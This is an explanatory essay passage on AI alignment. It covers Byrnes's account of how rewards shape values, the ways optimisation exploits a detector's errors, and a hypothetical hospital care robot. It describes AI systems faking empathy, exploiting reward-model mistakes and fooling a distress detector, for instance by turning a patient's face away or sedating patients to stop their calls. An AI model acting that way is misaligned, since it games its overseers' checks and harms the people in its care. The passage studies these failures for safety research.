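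A system must understand what a person meant by an instruction to follow it well, but the same understanding helps it deceive that person. This is a direct objection to relying on theory of mind for good values. Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, describes psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths to care about others and ended up teaching them to fake empathy better.

Recognizing and caring are harder to separate in language models. Byrnes attributes most of the abilities of current models to imitation. A model trained to continue human text learns to produce what people would write in similar circumstances, and it picks up human-like desires and habits along the way. Learning how a kind person responds to distress can therefore also make the model respond kindly. For this reason, Byrnes thinks it makes sense to take some comfort from the apparent niceness of current language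 models, but expects imitation to offer less protection as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks however the model achieves it.

So the objection is strongest for a system that learns mainly from reward, and weaker for one that imitates people. But the benefit of imitation comes from copying what people do, and a vision network trained to match recordings from V1 or IT doesn't do that.

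### A search for errors is unlike blur

Training a system to maximize a score favors whatever the scorer overrates, as with the reward models described earlier. This makes it more like a white-box attack than like blur or noise, which don't target a network's weaknesses.

Suppose a detector scores plans for making a patient comfortable, and one plan in 1,000 is a bad plan that it wrongly scores above every good one. If a robot considers a single plan at random, it has a 0.1% chance of finding such an error. If it considers *n* unrelated plans and picks the highest score, the chance that it picks a bad plan for this reason is

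$$1-(1-p)^n$$

where *p* is the detector's error rate. With 5,000 plans, that is 99.3%. A detector with a tenth as many errors lowers it to 39%, but a robot that considers 50,000 plans gets back to 99.3%. Greater robustness helps, but a proportionally larger search cancels the gain.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, applies this concern to methods that use a "helper" AI system to train or check the "main" system, which acts in the world. It rates the risk that the main system will exploit the helper's mistakes as high for training with a learned reward model and low to medium for imitation, where the main system only has to match examples. The ratings are subjective, but the reasoning behind them is sound.

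Even a highly capable system can be vulnerable to such a search. FAR.AI trained a program specifically to beat the Go program KataGo. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. KataGo had trained to beat opponents, so a distress detector that had never faced one would probably be easier to fool.

How much damage such errors cause depends on how hard the system searches. According to *Foom & Doom 2*, developers of language models usually penalize large departures from the original model during training on human feedback, which limits the search. Without that limit, a language model may produce high-scoring nonsense, which is useless but fairly harmless. Byrnes worries about a future system that can carry out long plans in the real world, because it could exploit the score competently.

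Brain-like perception might leave fewer errors to find. But people are also vulnerable to attacks built with a good model of their vision, so copying human perception would not by itself produce a score that is safe to maximize.

### Byrnes's account of human motivation

People's brains have much the same learning machinery, yet their values differ widely. Mineault and colleagues point out that even identical twins can lead very different lives. So this machinery doesn't determine a person's values on its own.

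Byrnes explains where values come from by dividing the brain into two interacting parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, makes up more than 90% of the brain and learns during a person's life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives and sends rewards to the learning subsystem. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, published in Asterisk, calls this a remarkable synthesis of the research. Its writer had proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specific training signals into the brain.

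Byrnes compares people with squirrels. Their cortices may run similar learning algorithms, but a human brainstem might reward high social status while a squirrel's rewards burying nuts. A simple rule for learning from reward shows how this works. After trying an action *a* and receiving a reward *r*, the learner updates the action's value *Q*:

$$Q(a)\leftarrow Q(a)+\eta\,\bigl(r-Q(a)\bigr)$$

where *η* sets the size of the step. With small steps, *Q* settles near the average reward for that action. The rule works equally well whether the reward is for helping a neighbor, burying a nut or raising a bank balance.

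On this account, an engineer who copied only the cortical learning algorithm would still have to choose the system's reward. The copy might learn quickly and see well, but it would pursue whatever that reward taught it to. Byrnes expects such a system to treat people as objects to exploit unless its designers build in something like human social drives, and says that nobody yet knows how to write those drives as code. Replacing backpropagation with a more brain-like rule would not supply them.

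Byrnes argues in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* that a loving upbringing would not be enough. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving human families, and some of these animals have badly injured people. His proposal requires both suitable innate social instincts and suitable life experience. Culture clearly matters too, since people who grow up in different societies have different ideas of a good life.

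Copying the instincts as well would still not guarantee good behavior. The AI system would probably have no human body or childhood, and it might think with many more simulated neurons than a brain contains, so its designers couldn't predict its behavior just from what they know of humans. They would need a detailed theory of how instincts and experience produce moral judgment, which doesn't exist yet.

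Byrnes's account is also a theory about brain circuits that researchers only partly understand, and its division into two parts may be too simple. But the main objection to copying the learning algorithm alone requires only that rewards shape what a learner pursues and that the learning rule doesn't specify those rewards, so it doesn't depend on where in the brain the drives are.

### When partial robustness may be enough

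Some alignment researchers reply that a system doesn't need a perfect concept of harm, because people don't have one either and many of them still behave well. Alex Turner makes a version of this argument in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*. Turner argues that an agent that cares only about a score for producing diamonds does not care about diamonds, and has an incentive to find plans that the scorer overrates. An agent that cares about diamonds has no such incentive, because fooling itself would leave it with fewer diamonds.

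In a hospital, a robot whose goal is a low reading on a distress detector might turn the patient's face away from the camera. A robot whose goal is to make the patient feel better would clean a dirty lens, because a false reading would stop it from helping. Both robots could use the same detector. The second robot needs a detector that is good enough for ordinary use and for showing when to ask for help, but the detector doesn't need to withstand determined attempts by the robot itself to fool it.

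*Foom & Doom 2* partly agrees. Byrnes objects to treating "optimization pressure" as an outside force that inevitably finds every flaw in a system's values, since the system chooses what to optimize and how. A person who sincerely wants to be a good friend uses their intelligence to be one, rather than to look for loopholes in the rules of friendship. FAR.AI likewise says that a main system with good goals isn't necessarily dangerous just because others can exploit it. FAR.AI worries more about errors in helper systems, because these can give the main system bad goals.

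This reply weakens the claim that values must withstand every attack, but it assumes that the system already cares about the right thing. During training, the system may be rewarded for fooling the detector before it has a stable wish for patients to feel better. It may also learn a subtly wrong goal, such as keeping patients still. A robot that wants patients to be still won't try to deceive itself about whether they are moving, but it will have no reason to suspect that its goal is wrong. Outsiders can also exploit errors that the robot would never seek out.

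Continued learning could correct some of an AI system's mistakes, but only if the system receives an accurate reward afterward. Byrnes argues that when a system keeps learning as it acts, each new experience quickly becomes part of its training, so how well it generalizes beforehand matters less. The main exceptions are actions it can't undo and experiences it deliberately avoids. For example, a robot that speaks too loudly to a patient can learn to speak more quietly, but if it gives a fatal dose, learning from the mistake can't save that patient.

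Partial robustness therefore seems enough for a system that has roughly the right goal, can ask for help and avoids irreversible actions when in doubt. Human-like perception could help such a system, but whether it would help the system acquire the right goal is a separate question.

### A care robot and an unfamiliar patient

Suppose a robot checks on hospital patients at night. During its training, patients in distress usually grimaced, cried or said that something was wrong. A new patient has Parkinson's disease, which can make a person's face less expressive, and speaks too quietly for the robot to understand. The patient is in pain. They are breathing fast and keep pulling at the blanket, but their face hardly moves.

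If the robot relies mainly on faces, it records the patient as calm and moves on. A system that combined cues from breathing, posture and movement, as an experienced nurse does, might avoid this perceptual failure. A less experienced nurse might also miss the pain, but other staff could foresee that mistake and warn the nurse about it. More human-like representations could help the robot recognize the pain, or at least fail in a way that staff know to expect.

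Now suppose the robot recognizes the pain correctly, but its training rewarded it whenever a patient stopped calling for help. It can give a sedative or look for the cause of the pain. The sedative always stops the calls but relieves the pain only 30% of the time, while looking for the cause does both 70% of the time. Under the learning rule above, a reward of 1 for stopping the calls gives the sedative a value of 1.0 and looking for the cause a value of 0.7, so the robot sedates the patient. If the reward of 1 were for relieving the pain instead, the values would be 0.3 and 0.7, and the robot would look for the cause, even though its perception would be the same.

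Staff could distinguish the two failures by telling the robot, through a channel it trusts, that the patient is in pain. The table shows what each kind of robot would do.

| What the robot perceives | If it seeks to relieve pain | If it seeks to stop calls |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizes the pain | Looks for the cause | Sedates the patient if they call |
| Misses the pain | Leaves, but helps once told | Leaves, and being told makes no difference unless it expects a call |

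Better perception would fix the robot that tries to relieve pain but fails to detect it. With the same improvement, the robot whose goal is to stop patients' calls could become more dangerous, because if it learned to recognize pain before patients called out, it could sedate them earlier.

A perceptual failure during training can also cause a value failure. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers giving AI systems a "sympathy reward", which is positive when the system thinks someone it regards as a friend feels pleasure and negative when it thinks they are suffering. He suggests that people's innate responses to cues such as faces, speech and touch help determine who receives their sympathy. If the robot's reward depended on similar cues and didn't register pain in patients with still faces, the robot might learn that helping them brings no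 reward. If so, telling it about their pain would change little, because it would not have learned to value relieving it.

A sympathy reward can also affect what a system notices. People sometimes ignore another person's suffering because it feels better to do so. A robot that received a negative reward each time it noticed pain might learn to spend less time with patients who were likely to be in pain. This would look like poor perception, but a better camera wouldn't fix it. Staff would have to check whether the robot avoided those patients even when it could see them clearly.

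Even accurate sympathy could lead to bad care if it were the robot's only motive, since the robot might keep every patient drugged and happy. Byrnes thinks people avoid this partly because they also want others' approval and take pride in respecting others' wishes. A patient might choose to stay awake and in some pain to talk to their family, and the robot would have to recognize and care about both the pain and the choice.
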